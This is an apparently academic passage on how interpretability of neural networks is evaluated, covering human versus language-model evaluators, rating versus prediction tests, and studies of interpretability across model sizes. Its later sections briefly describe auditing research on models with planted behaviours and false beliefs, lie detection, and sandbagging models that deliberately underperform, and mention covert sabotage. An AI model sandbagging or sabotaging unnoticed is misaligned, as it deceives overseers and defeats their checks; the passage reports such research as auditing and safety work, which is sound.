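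Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object that the three categories describe the tests and not what they measure. They distinguish three steps: an explanation gives people information, the information helps them understand the system, and this understanding helps them achieve something else, such as a fair decision. A satisfaction questionnaire and a prediction test can both be human-grounded, but the questionnaire assesses the information and the prediction test assesses understanding. Testing only the last step is also risky, because an explanation might increase trust just by making an output look justified.

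In the apartment experiments, forward simulation tested whether people understood the model. Catching its mistake also required them to notice the odd layout and use what they knew, so the two results can differ even if both tests are sound. Anyone who holds the scalar view would then have to say which of these steps interpretability refers to.

### Language models in place of people

Researchers now also use language models as stand-ins for human participants. These studies involve no people, as in functionally grounded evaluation, but they take their task and scoring from human tests, so they don't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

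In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models repeat a study in which people used explanations to judge whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving or whether a chemical was safe. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results varied between models and depended on whether a model had access to its earlier answers. *ConSim* (2025) also uses language models in place of people to test explanations based on concepts, as an approximation that might justify a later human study.

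Kenny and colleagues tried 14 language models on adapted versions of five human studies. For four of the studies, they measured how closely each model's ranking of the explanations matched the human ranking. The average correlation was 0.76 for making people want to watch a recommended film, 0.71 for teaching people something, 0.67 for helping them decide when to rely on an AI, and 0.57 for helping them improve a model. The last three studies compared only three conditions each, so a correlation of 0.5 means the model's ranking swapped two neighbouring conditions.

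Kenny and colleagues report an overall average of 0.65, but the figure it includes from the fifth study is of a different kind. That figure measures how strongly the models' willingness to follow advice fell as the advice became more demanding. People's willingness fell only moderately, so a higher figure does not mean closer agreement with people.

A stand-in for human participants can rank explanations correctly without matching people's scores. Kenny and colleagues show that the order stays correct if the stand-in's errors for two explanations differ by less than the gap between the human averages. In the teaching study, people answered 63.6% of questions correctly after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. A language model that did 10 points better than people with counterfactual explanations and 9 points better with causal ones would score 73.6% and 70.4%, preserving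 the order. If it did 13 points better with causal explanations, it would score 74.4% on those and the order would reverse. Stand-ins are therefore most reliable when the human averages are far apart, but researchers could also detect such large differences with relatively few people.

More capable language models are not always better stand-ins for people. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly for teaching and reliance, but its correlation with the human order for improving a model was −0.5. In a text-classification task, the language models did so well without explanations that adding them could make little difference. Kenny and colleagues intend stand-ins to complement studies with people, and researchers would have to keep checking new stand-ins against human results.

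Sometimes, though, the intended user is a language model. If developers plan to have AI agents audit new models, an auditing game played by such an agent tests the real user on something close to the real task. This test would be application-grounded if the definition didn't require a human.

A language model with public weights also has an advantage as a standard observer, because any laboratory can run the same copy and the model doesn't learn from one test to the next unless researchers include its earlier answers in its input. This makes it closer to a fixed reference, like water in measurements of solubility, than an engineer with a particular job title could be. But the score would measure how interpretable networks are to that language model, and researchers would again need a human test to use it as evidence about people.

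Each kind of evaluation fixes some of the things that a degree of interpretability may depend on and leaves others open:

| Kind | Audience | Purpose | Score | Parts of the network considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users, often experts | One real task | Success at that task | Whatever the tool shows the users |
| Human-grounded | Volunteers, often without special training | Left open | Choices or predictions in a simplified task | Whatever the explanation shows them |
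| Functionally grounded | None | Left open | The value of a formula | Whatever the formula counts, such as units or weights |
| Language-model stand-in | One language model with one prompt | Usually that of the human study it copies | The language model's choices or predictions | Whatever the explanation contains once researchers put it into a prompt |

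## Feeling of understanding versus success at prediction

Researchers can ask people how clear an explanation is, how satisfied they are with it or how confident it makes them. They can also have people use the explanation, for example to predict a model's output or the effect of a change. The study that compared seven formulas with human judgement collected only ratings, while the apartment-price experiments scored what people did. Ratings are much quicker to collect, and if they matched success at prediction, either could be used to measure interpretability. If they don't match, one network could feel clearer than another but be harder to predict.

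### How much an explanation helps

Explanation utility is the difference an explanation makes to people's predictions:

utility = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

An explanation can be true, clear and popular and still have no utility. Suppose the bank's perceptron approves an applicant who has everything except a guarantor and so gets six points, one more than necessary. The bank explains that the applicant has a steady job, which makes repayment likely, and people rate this explanation 6 out of 7. They then have to predict what the bank would decide after each of four changes:

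| Change | New points | Correct answer | Usual answer without the explanation | Usual answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the job | 3 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Loses the savings | 4 | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Closes the account | 5 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Finds a guarantor | 8 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

People predict correctly three times out of four with or without the explanation, so its utility is zero. It only repeats what they already assumed. A list of the points and the threshold would raise their accuracy to 100%, giving it a utility of 0.25, even if they found it less satisfying to read.

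Researchers have to measure how accurately people predict without the explanation, because that accuracy can be above chance. Colin and colleagues checked a popular test in which people see example images for a unit and then pick which of two new images strongly activates it. When the examples gave almost no information about the unit, people were still right 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. In an earlier study, the first network had scored higher than the second, 83% to 80%, but subtracting these baselines reversed the order.

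Utility is how much an explanation improves people's accuracy at predicting a network, so it describes the explanation rather than the network. If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.92 for network A and from 0.50 to 0.80 for network B, it is far more useful for B, but people still predict A more accurately. Comparing explanations requires knowing the gain in accuracy, and comparing networks also requires knowing the final accuracy.

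### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people tend to overestimate their understanding of how everyday things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

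People often think they understand how things work better than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. In their studies, people overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later studies found the illusion in experts as well as novices, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that it may affect scientists' explanations too. This is a concern for interpretability research, much of which tries to explain mechanisms.

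One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how its parts produce its behavior. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to know how to connect a phone. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot every day might feel they understand it because they know what to ask. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also treat information they could easily look up or get from an AI as their own knowledge.

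It is less clear why trying to explain something lowers people's ratings of their own understanding. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found in three preregistered studies that people who had tried to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about how snow forms. The attempt may make people more cautious about everything, rather than only showing them gaps in their knowledge of that particular thing, as the usual account holds. If so, asking engineers to explain a network before they rate their understanding of it would lower their ratings, but would not necessarily make the ratings distinguish well between networks.

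### Why the sense of understanding is weak evidence

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the feeling of understanding is a poor sign that an explanation is correct. Galen presumably had that feeling when he attributed melancholy to an excess of black bile, as did Ptolemy when he placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. Trout traces much of the feeling to overconfidence and hindsight bias.

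Hindsight is one reason a feeling of understanding can differ from success at prediction. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, researchers asked people how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had happened, and after three to six months 84% of them showed this bias. Someone reading an explanation of a network's output also already knows the outcome, so it may seem to follow from almost any reasonable story.

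The other bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 study, people picked the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time, or odds of less than 3 to 1. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85–90% of the time. Physicists and economists are also overconfident about questions in their own fields. Trout worries that the feeling of understanding leads people to stop looking for a better explanation.

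The 1977 study was about facts, and Trout assumes the same holds for explanations. The illusion of explanatory depth supports this assumption, since people seem to overrate their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts. Trout also mentions evidence that intensive feedback can remove overconfidence, but notes that scientists rarely get such feedback. Interpretability researchers can get it more easily than most scientists, because they can predict a network's output on a new input and then run the network to check.

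Overconfident people could still rank networks correctly if they overrated their understanding of every network by the same amount. In the 1977 study, people were right more often when they gave extreme odds than when they gave odds of 100 to 1, so their confidence carried some information. Testing whether ratings can rank explanations or networks requires checking whether higher ratings go with better predictions.

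### Ratings and predictions compared

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured both people's feeling of understanding and their success at predicting a model's output, for five kinds of explanation. LIME lists and weights the features that matter most to the output near a given input. Anchor gives a rule, and inputs that satisfy it usually get the same output. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that change the output, and Prototype shows a similar known case. Composite combines all four. The models were neural networks that predicted whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

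The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted its output for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose inputs the model got right half the time, so people could not do well just by knowing the right answer.

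Only two improvements were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and Prototype raised it by 10 points on the counterfactual tests. Even these could be partly luck, because Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one of them would look significant by chance.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For the income data, the average ratings and changes in accuracy were:

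| Explanation | Rating | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Composite | 5.10 | +0.3 |
| Anchor | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Decision Boundary | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Prototype | 4.20 | +1.7 |

Composite was rated highly but had almost no measured utility, although its true effect could be about 10 points in either direction. One of the film reviews suggests how an explanation can seem reasonable without helping. The model had judged the review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. In the edited review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet". Anchor's rule only described what happens when "bittersweet" is present, so it didn't help people predict what would happen without it.

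Across individual answers, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict correctly. On the income data, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. At the upper end of that range, explanations rated 6 would go with about 10 points more accuracy than those rated 4, which is nearly as much as LIME's total benefit. The study therefore gives little reason to rely on ratings, but as Hase and Bansal acknowledge, it does not show that they are useless.

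### Confidence in one vision network

In the study of six vision transformers, participants who described a feature also rated their confidence in the description from 1 to 5. They were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, with an average of 3.68. But DINOv2 came last on localizability and on agreement between descriptions, and second to last on how well the descriptions matched the images. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model "can feel more interpretable than it is", and add that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

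Most of the mismatch comes from DINOv2. Without it, the order by confidence is ViT-B, CLIP, ViT-S, DINOv3 and SigLIP, which matches the order by localizability except that CLIP and ViT-S are swapped. All six confidence averages also lie between 3.38 and 3.68, so small errors could change their order. Confidence might therefore be a fair guide for many networks and badly misleading for a few. That would still be a serious problem for anyone who uses it to choose a network, because the network with the highest average confidence may be one of the exceptions.

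### Explanations written by language models

Language models write fluent explanations of their own answers, which may widen the gap between how well people feel they understand a model and how well they predict its answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, an older model. They predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

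Some explanations misled people. After reading one that compared the dangers of delivering mail with those of riskier jobs, a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the new question.

The researchers ran a similar test with two language models as the predictors. On average, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. These averages also cover explanations by two other models, so they are not directly comparable with the human result, but the same kind of explanation clearly helped some readers much more than others. According to the title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models in this role "can bypass explanations", so high accuracy with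 an explanation is not evidence that the explanation helped.

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and people often read these steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well people can tell which steps mattered, using simple maths problems and two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. For a given sentence in the reasoning, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the given sentence again. The 80 participants saw four earlier sentences and had to pick the one whose deletion substantially changed the given sentence.

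Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Their expected performance was unrelated to their actual performance. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time. Agreement between readers is therefore weak evidence that they have read the text correctly.

The test may exaggerate the problem. In one example, the sentence that mattered was a remark about working step by step. Removing it changed how the model started its next sentence, but that doesn't show that the remark affected the solution. Participants may have looked for the facts the model needed, when the test was about what changed its wording. Participants' accuracy also differed between the models, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3-32B, so this kind of test can distinguish between networks even when people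 do badly on both.

Studies that collect only ratings cannot reveal such failures. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased how well people felt they understood visualisations of an AI's decisions, and how much they trusted the AI. Trust rose most among those whose sense of understanding rose most. This is good news if they did understand more, but their trust could have risen in the same way even if they did not. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) notes that earlier research has found that explanations can affect people's perceptions in ways that run counter to their actual performance.

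### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it. (Colin and colleagues use "plausibility" in a different sense.) A language model trained on human-written explanations may learn to produce plausible ones, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst kind for a judge who uses a model to predict reoffending and takes its explanation to be its real reasoning.

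"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need one. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. In the paper's example, an AI highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they follow the AI more often when it is right and make better decisions. But the highlights are random, so they don't show which words the AI used.

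Predicting a model's outputs is a better test of understanding than the feeling of having understood it. But two explanations can predict the same outputs while describing different steps, as two methods of computing XOR do, so someone who believes the wrong explanation will still predict every output correctly.

Predicting the effect of a change inside the network can distinguish between two explanations of how it detects that exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the network checks for "at least one" and "both", switching off the "both" check will make it wrongly answer yes when both inputs are 1 but leave its other answers correct. If it checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", switching off the "first but not second" check will make it wrongly answer no when only the first input is 1. Each explanation implies a specific error when a specific part is switched off,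 so the experiment can prove it wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a general requirement, because a check that no explanation could fail would support any explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg think faithfulness comes in degrees, because every useful explanation simplifies and so will be wrong about some inputs. An explanation might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. Faithfulness alone is not enough for interpretability. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could learn from it what a large network does.

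### Whether prediction is all there is

If feelings of understanding are unreliable, one might conclude that understanding a network is just predicting it, and Trout describes evidence that could encourage this view. Hiring and admissions officers often feel that they learn a lot about applicants from interviews, but they predict applicants' performance less well than simple statistical rules that ignore the interviews.

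A person can predict a network's outputs perfectly without understanding the network. A network with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible input combinations, so someone could print a table of all its outputs and look up every answer without knowing which inputs matter or why. Such a table is impossible for large networks, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the network and predict its outputs exactly. A prediction test therefore has to limit people's time and tools, or every network will get the same perfect score.

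A defender of the view could reply that the person with the table can't predict what would happen if someone changed a weight or added an input. The table could also cover changes to the weights, but it would quickly become too large to make. Switching each of 100 weights on or off gives about 10³⁰ versions of a network. In practice, correctly predicting the effects of many unfamiliar changes is therefore good evidence of understanding, even though a large enough table could in principle produce the same answers.

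People can also understand a mechanism but fail to predict what it does. Suppose a network multiplies two four-digit numbers, and an engineer has traced every step of its method. The engineer will probably still fail to predict its output for 4,817 and 3,962 within ten seconds. A calculator would make the prediction possible without teaching the engineer anything about the network. Trout cites another example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Investigators can often identify what contributed to a plane crash, such as fatigue, bad weather and a misunderstanding over the radio. They could not have predicted the crash from these factors, because the same things happen on many flights that land safely.

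Barez and colleagues describe interpretability as trying to understand why models behave as they do, rather than only observing what they output. A score based only on predicting outputs would not measure that understanding. It would also penalise networks whose calculations are long but easy to follow.

### Understanding as an ability

Another option is to treat understanding as an ability, which is more than a feeling and broader than predicting exact outputs. The philosopher Henk de Regt defended such an account in *Making Sense of Understanding* (2004), a reply to Trout. He accepts that a feeling is not enough but argues that understanding, in a pragmatic sense, still matters for gaining knowledge.

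In a 2005 paper, de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as many moving molecules can see, without calculating the new pressure, that heating it in a sealed container makes the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises.

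This test handles both problem cases well. The engineer can say at once that the multiplying network's output will be about 20 million, that it will end in 4, and that doubling one input will double the output. The person with the table can't say what a change would do without looking it up. To test people's understanding of a neural network this way, researchers might describe a change to an input or an internal part and ask whether the probability of a certain output will rise, fall or stay the same. Guesses would be right about 33% of the time if the three answers were equally common. The researchers would not let people run the network, and would give them enough time to think but not to calculate.

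The score would depend on both the person and the network. De Regt holds that a theory's intelligibility depends partly on scientists' skills, which vary by period and field. An engineer who thinks geometrically might see what rotating a layer does, while a colleague who thinks in program code might not. A different explanation of the same network could reverse their scores.

According to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, Trout and de Regt both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions, but Trout treats it as an objective property of the person, while de Regt thinks it varies with context. On Trout's view, an engineer can be wrong about how well they understand a network, and a good test could reveal the error. But the test would measure the engineer's understanding, so its result would be a property of the network only if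 it were nearly the same whichever engineer took the test.

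## Trend lines across model sizes from human tests and real tasks

Researchers have to give people the same test on networks of several sizes to find out whether larger networks are easier or harder to understand. If volunteers correctly predict a small network's outputs 80% of the time and engineers correctly predict a large network's 85% of the time, the difference may come from who took the test rather than from the size of the network.

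### What a trend line needs

A fitted line reflects size only if several conditions hold:

- The audience is the same at every size, and nobody has an advantage from taking the test before.
- People answer the same question, with the same tools and the same amount of time.
- Researchers divide every network into parts by the same method.
- They score answers in the same way, and know what people would score with no useful information about the network.
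- The networks differ in size and in little else, such as design or training data.
- There are enough networks, spread over a wide enough range.
- Equal steps in the score stand for equal steps in understanding, if anyone wants to interpret the slope as well as its direction.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet. For a sparse autoencoder, "the same method" can mean the same number of features or the same number per dimension of activation space, and both can't stay fixed as the network grows. Colin and colleagues used ten features per dimension, which gave 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for ViT-B. They could instead have used 3,840 for both.

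The baseline score, which people get without useful information, can also differ between networks. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a language model to follow the rules it states about its own behaviour. Predictors that had not seen the rules then guessed the behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, up from 73.0%, so an equally good explanation had less room to improve the score. If larger models are more predictable in general, this room will shrink as model size increases, so researchers have to measure the baseline at every size.

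The fewer networks a study tests, the stronger the correlation between score and size has to be to reach statistical significance. The correlation has to reach about 0.95 with four networks and about 0.67 with nine.

### Nine vision networks

The main human study of scale is *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023). They had reason to expect larger networks to be easier to understand, because a larger network has more units and so might need less superposition, and because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

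They tested nine image networks, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some comparisons varied the amount of training data instead, such as one between a ResNet-50 trained on about a million labelled images and another trained on 400 million captioned images. From each network they drew 84 units, choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that the later layers, which have more units in many networks, would not dominate the sample.

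In each trial, one side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other side showed nine that activate it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and people had to pick the one that activates the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The example images were either photographs or synthetic images that an algorithm had generated to activate the unit.

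Crowd workers gave 133,310 responses covering 767 units, and 76,000 of these responses passed every quality check. Each participant did 40 real trials, and 30 people judged each unit. The researchers barred people from taking part twice, since practice might improve their performance. A technical fault let some workers take part again, so the researchers discarded 10,570 otherwise acceptable responses.

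When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and the newest designs (ConvNeXt and the vision transformers) scored somewhat lower. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Networks with more training data or higher accuracy at classifying images were not easier to understand either.

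This is evidence against part of Olah's curve, on which image classifiers become more interpretable as they become more capable, until they reach roughly human level. The study doesn't test the earlier part of the curve, because Olah's example was the step from AlexNet to InceptionV1, and the nine models it covered didn't include AlexNet.

### What a flat line can hide

Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of ten percentage points between networks, which they considered large enough to matter in practice, so it could miss smaller differences. In their pilot, scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points across units. An average over 84 units therefore has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two networks is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way.

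ConvNeXt-B is 13 times as large as GoogLeNet but scored lower, so the data don't suggest that interpretability rises with size. But a flat trend over a thirteenfold range is weak evidence about networks a thousand times larger. If interpretability rose by 4 points with every tenfold increase in size, ConvNeXt-B would score about 4.5 points higher than GoogLeNet, which a comparison of the two could easily miss. At the same rate, a network with 89 billion parameters would score another 12 points higher.

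An average can also stay flat while parts of the network change in opposite directions. In the two networks trained on 400 million captioned images, later layers were clearly easier to understand than earlier ones. This gap was much smaller in networks of the same design trained on less data. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large datasets may make later layers more interpretable while making early ones less so.

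The researchers also made the test as easy as they could. For each unit, they took the examples and the new photographs from the 200 or so images that activated it most and the 200 or so that activated it least, out of roughly 1.28 million. They then repeated the test with less extreme photographs on two networks. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of all images did. Even so, people did much worse, and with synthetic examples they did little better than guessing. People who can recognise the images that activate a unit most may therefore know little about how it usually behaves.

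Almost every unit became harder to judge, some much more than others, and a unit's score on the easy version poorly predicted its score on a harder one. If the ranking of units changes with the photographs, the ranking of networks might too. Nobody knows whether it does, because only the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained on captions were tested on the harder versions, and both are about the same size.

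The result also depends on the kind of explanation. Units that people understood well from photographs were often not the ones they understood well from synthetic images. The two sets of scores correlated strongly in some networks but not in others. Scores with synthetic images tended to fall as networks became more accurate, while scores with photographs did not.

The usual settings for generating the synthetic images came from work on GoogLeNet and did not suit other networks, so using them everywhere would have favoured GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted the settings for each unit until the images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph. They left the vision transformers out of this part because they had no method they trusted to generate images for those networks.

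### A test people could pass without understanding the unit

People can sometimes choose correctly in this test by elimination. If the images that activate a unit least all show corn, they can reject a new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which contain almost no information about what activates it.

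People should have fallen to 50%, but over 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and 1,840 for ViT-B/32 they did better than that. As mentioned earlier, subtracting each network's own baseline reverses their order:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with nearly uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

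ViT-B/32 has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50. It appears slightly harder to understand than ResNet-50 based on the original scores, but slightly easier based on the gains.

Subtraction is only one way to correct for a baseline. Suppose people understand a share *k* of the units and are always right about those, while on the rest they score the baseline *b*. Then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *b*, so *k* = (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

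For ResNet-50 this gives 23.0/40.0, or 57.5%, and for ViT-B/32 it gives 26.4/46.4, or 56.9%. ResNet-50 is ahead again, but the two are practically tied. With a baseline of 50% for both, the same formula would have given 66% and 60%.

The reversal could also be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the baselines extend about two points either way, and the original scores also have errors. ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points, but by a rough calculation the uncertainty in that lead is five or six points. The control experiment is therefore good evidence that raw scores from this test can mislead, but it only weakly indicates which of the two networks is easier to understand.

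The correction arguably goes too far, because the control gives no weight to knowing what a unit does not respond to, which is a small part of understanding it. But anyone who wants to count that knowledge would still have to explain why it should count for more in one network than in another.

Nobody has published baselines for the other seven networks. The two known baselines differ by 6.4 points, which is more than many of the differences between networks that a trend line would have to fit. Until someone measures the rest, the line could slope gently up or down.

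When people judge single units in vision networks of up to 89 million parameters by the images that produce the most extreme activations, they do not find units in larger networks much easier to interpret. This finding does not extend to language models, circuits or features spread across many units. If larger networks spread their features differently, a test of single units would partly measure that difference.

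Colin and colleagues' own tests use features from sparse autoencoders and give participants no wrong answer to eliminate. They include only one pair of networks that differ mainly in size, ViT-S and ViT-B. The larger one scored higher on localizability and on agreement between descriptions, and the two tied on plausibility. The autoencoders reconstructed both networks' activations about equally well, so reconstruction quality does not explain the difference. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, and Colin and colleagues leave open what happens at larger sizes.

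The two studies also had different results on what makes a network's parts easy to understand. Colin and colleagues found that networks score higher when their features are active in small, confined regions. Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within each network and found almost no relation between how concentrated a unit's activity is and how well people understood it. These findings may not conflict, since the measures differ and a pattern between networks need not hold within them, but the difference is still a reason not to join the two sets of results into one longer trend line.

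Size matters more clearly for models that people can read in full. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports that Piltaver and colleagues found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and how well people could interpret them. Other work the paper reviews suggests that the effect depends on the reader, since people who know little about the subject find complex models especially hard, while experts can distrust explanations that are too short.

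### Real tasks at several sizes

Nobody seems to have published a study in which people did the same real interpretability task, such as an audit with a known answer, on networks of several sizes. The closest studies either leave out the network's internals or replace the people with software.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models from three families. The published sizes range from 350 million to 176 billion parameters, but OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4, one of the 32. They also asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right. People often overlooked errors, and at every level of difficulty the models made some that people missed. Larger models trained to follow instructions were right more often than early models, but they were also more likely to give a plausible wrong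 answer where early models had often avoided the question. Checking answers is a real task that matters for safety, but people can do it without understanding anything about the model, for example by using their knowledge of geography to spot a mistake about the size of a city.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating an audit across model sizes. It covers 33 models trained to have some peculiarity, such as a love of cats or false beliefs about baking. These were made from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The method runs the original and the altered model on the same unrelated text, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and looks at which words the difference corresponds to. An AI agent then used the results to work out what the training had been about.

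With the activation differences, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models after asking each five questions. Without them, it did so for 39% with 50 questions. When Minder and colleagues estimated how much each original model affected the agent's grades, most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero, and only the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was somewhat harder. Their statistical method avoided the common problem of assuming equal steps between grades.

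The study was not designed to measure a trend across model sizes, although its results look like another flat line. Different models had different peculiarities, and models of different sizes also differed in developer and design. Only the Qwen3 family had the same kind of false facts planted at two very different sizes, 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. The narrow training also made the traces unusually easy to read, and they mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed enough unrelated text into the training.

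Other recent work has similar gaps:

- Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to detect lies by four language models. The models had 24 to 72 billion parameters, a threefold range, and came from four different families.
- Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations did not improve predictions for either an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model or a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each model's questions came from its own odd behaviour, so the two sizes did not face the same test.
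- Sheshadri and colleagues planted the 14 behaviours from *AuditBench* in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as well as in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. For the smaller models they report only checks that the behaviours were present, and no audits.

More evidence exists on whether a model's explanations of its own answers help other language models predict its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured the improvement in prediction as a share of the possible improvement and found values between 11.0% and 36.5%. Very weak models gave less helpful explanations, but beyond a modest level of capability, helpfulness had no clear relation to model size. The paper cites one earlier study that found a positive trend and two that found mixed or negative ones.

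An audit can also get easier with model size for reasons unrelated to understanding. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) describes a tool that detects whether particular data were used in training. The tool works better on larger models because they memorise more of their training data, so a rising trend line for it would not mean that larger models are easier to understand in other respects.

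### Why such studies are rare

Cost is one reason. Zimmermann and colleagues spent roughly nine cents per response, about $12,000 in total, because each trial took an untrained worker only a few seconds. An audit can take trained people hours or days and may produce a single result.

Learning is another problem, because someone who has found a flaw in a small model knows what to look for in the larger copy. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests. The researchers could not estimate how often such models would be caught, because they had only one team and ten models and could not repeat the game once the team knew the answers.

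The task also changes as models become more capable. Early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody relied on them for arithmetic or had to look for their rare mistakes. Later models can add numbers with dozens of digits but still sometimes fail at easy sums. Explaining arithmetic errors therefore means explaining a general inability in early models and occasional failures in later ones. Some behaviours, such as sabotaging a large software project without being noticed, may not exist in small models at all.

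### A design that would work

Researchers could start with one family of models that differ only in size. The Pythia language models come close, since their developers trained all of them on the same text in the same order, at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers would choose four sizes, each larger than the last by the same factor, and plant the same three behaviours in each, adjusting the training until every copy shows its behaviour about equally often. Mixing unrelated text into this training would make the traces it leaves less artificial. They would also prepare a copy at each size with the same amount of extra training but no planted behaviour.

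Each auditor would then examine one model of each size without meeting the same behaviour twice:

| Group of auditors | Smallest | Medium | Large | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | None |
| 2 | B | C | None | A |
| 3 | C | None | A | B |
| 4 | None | A | B | C |

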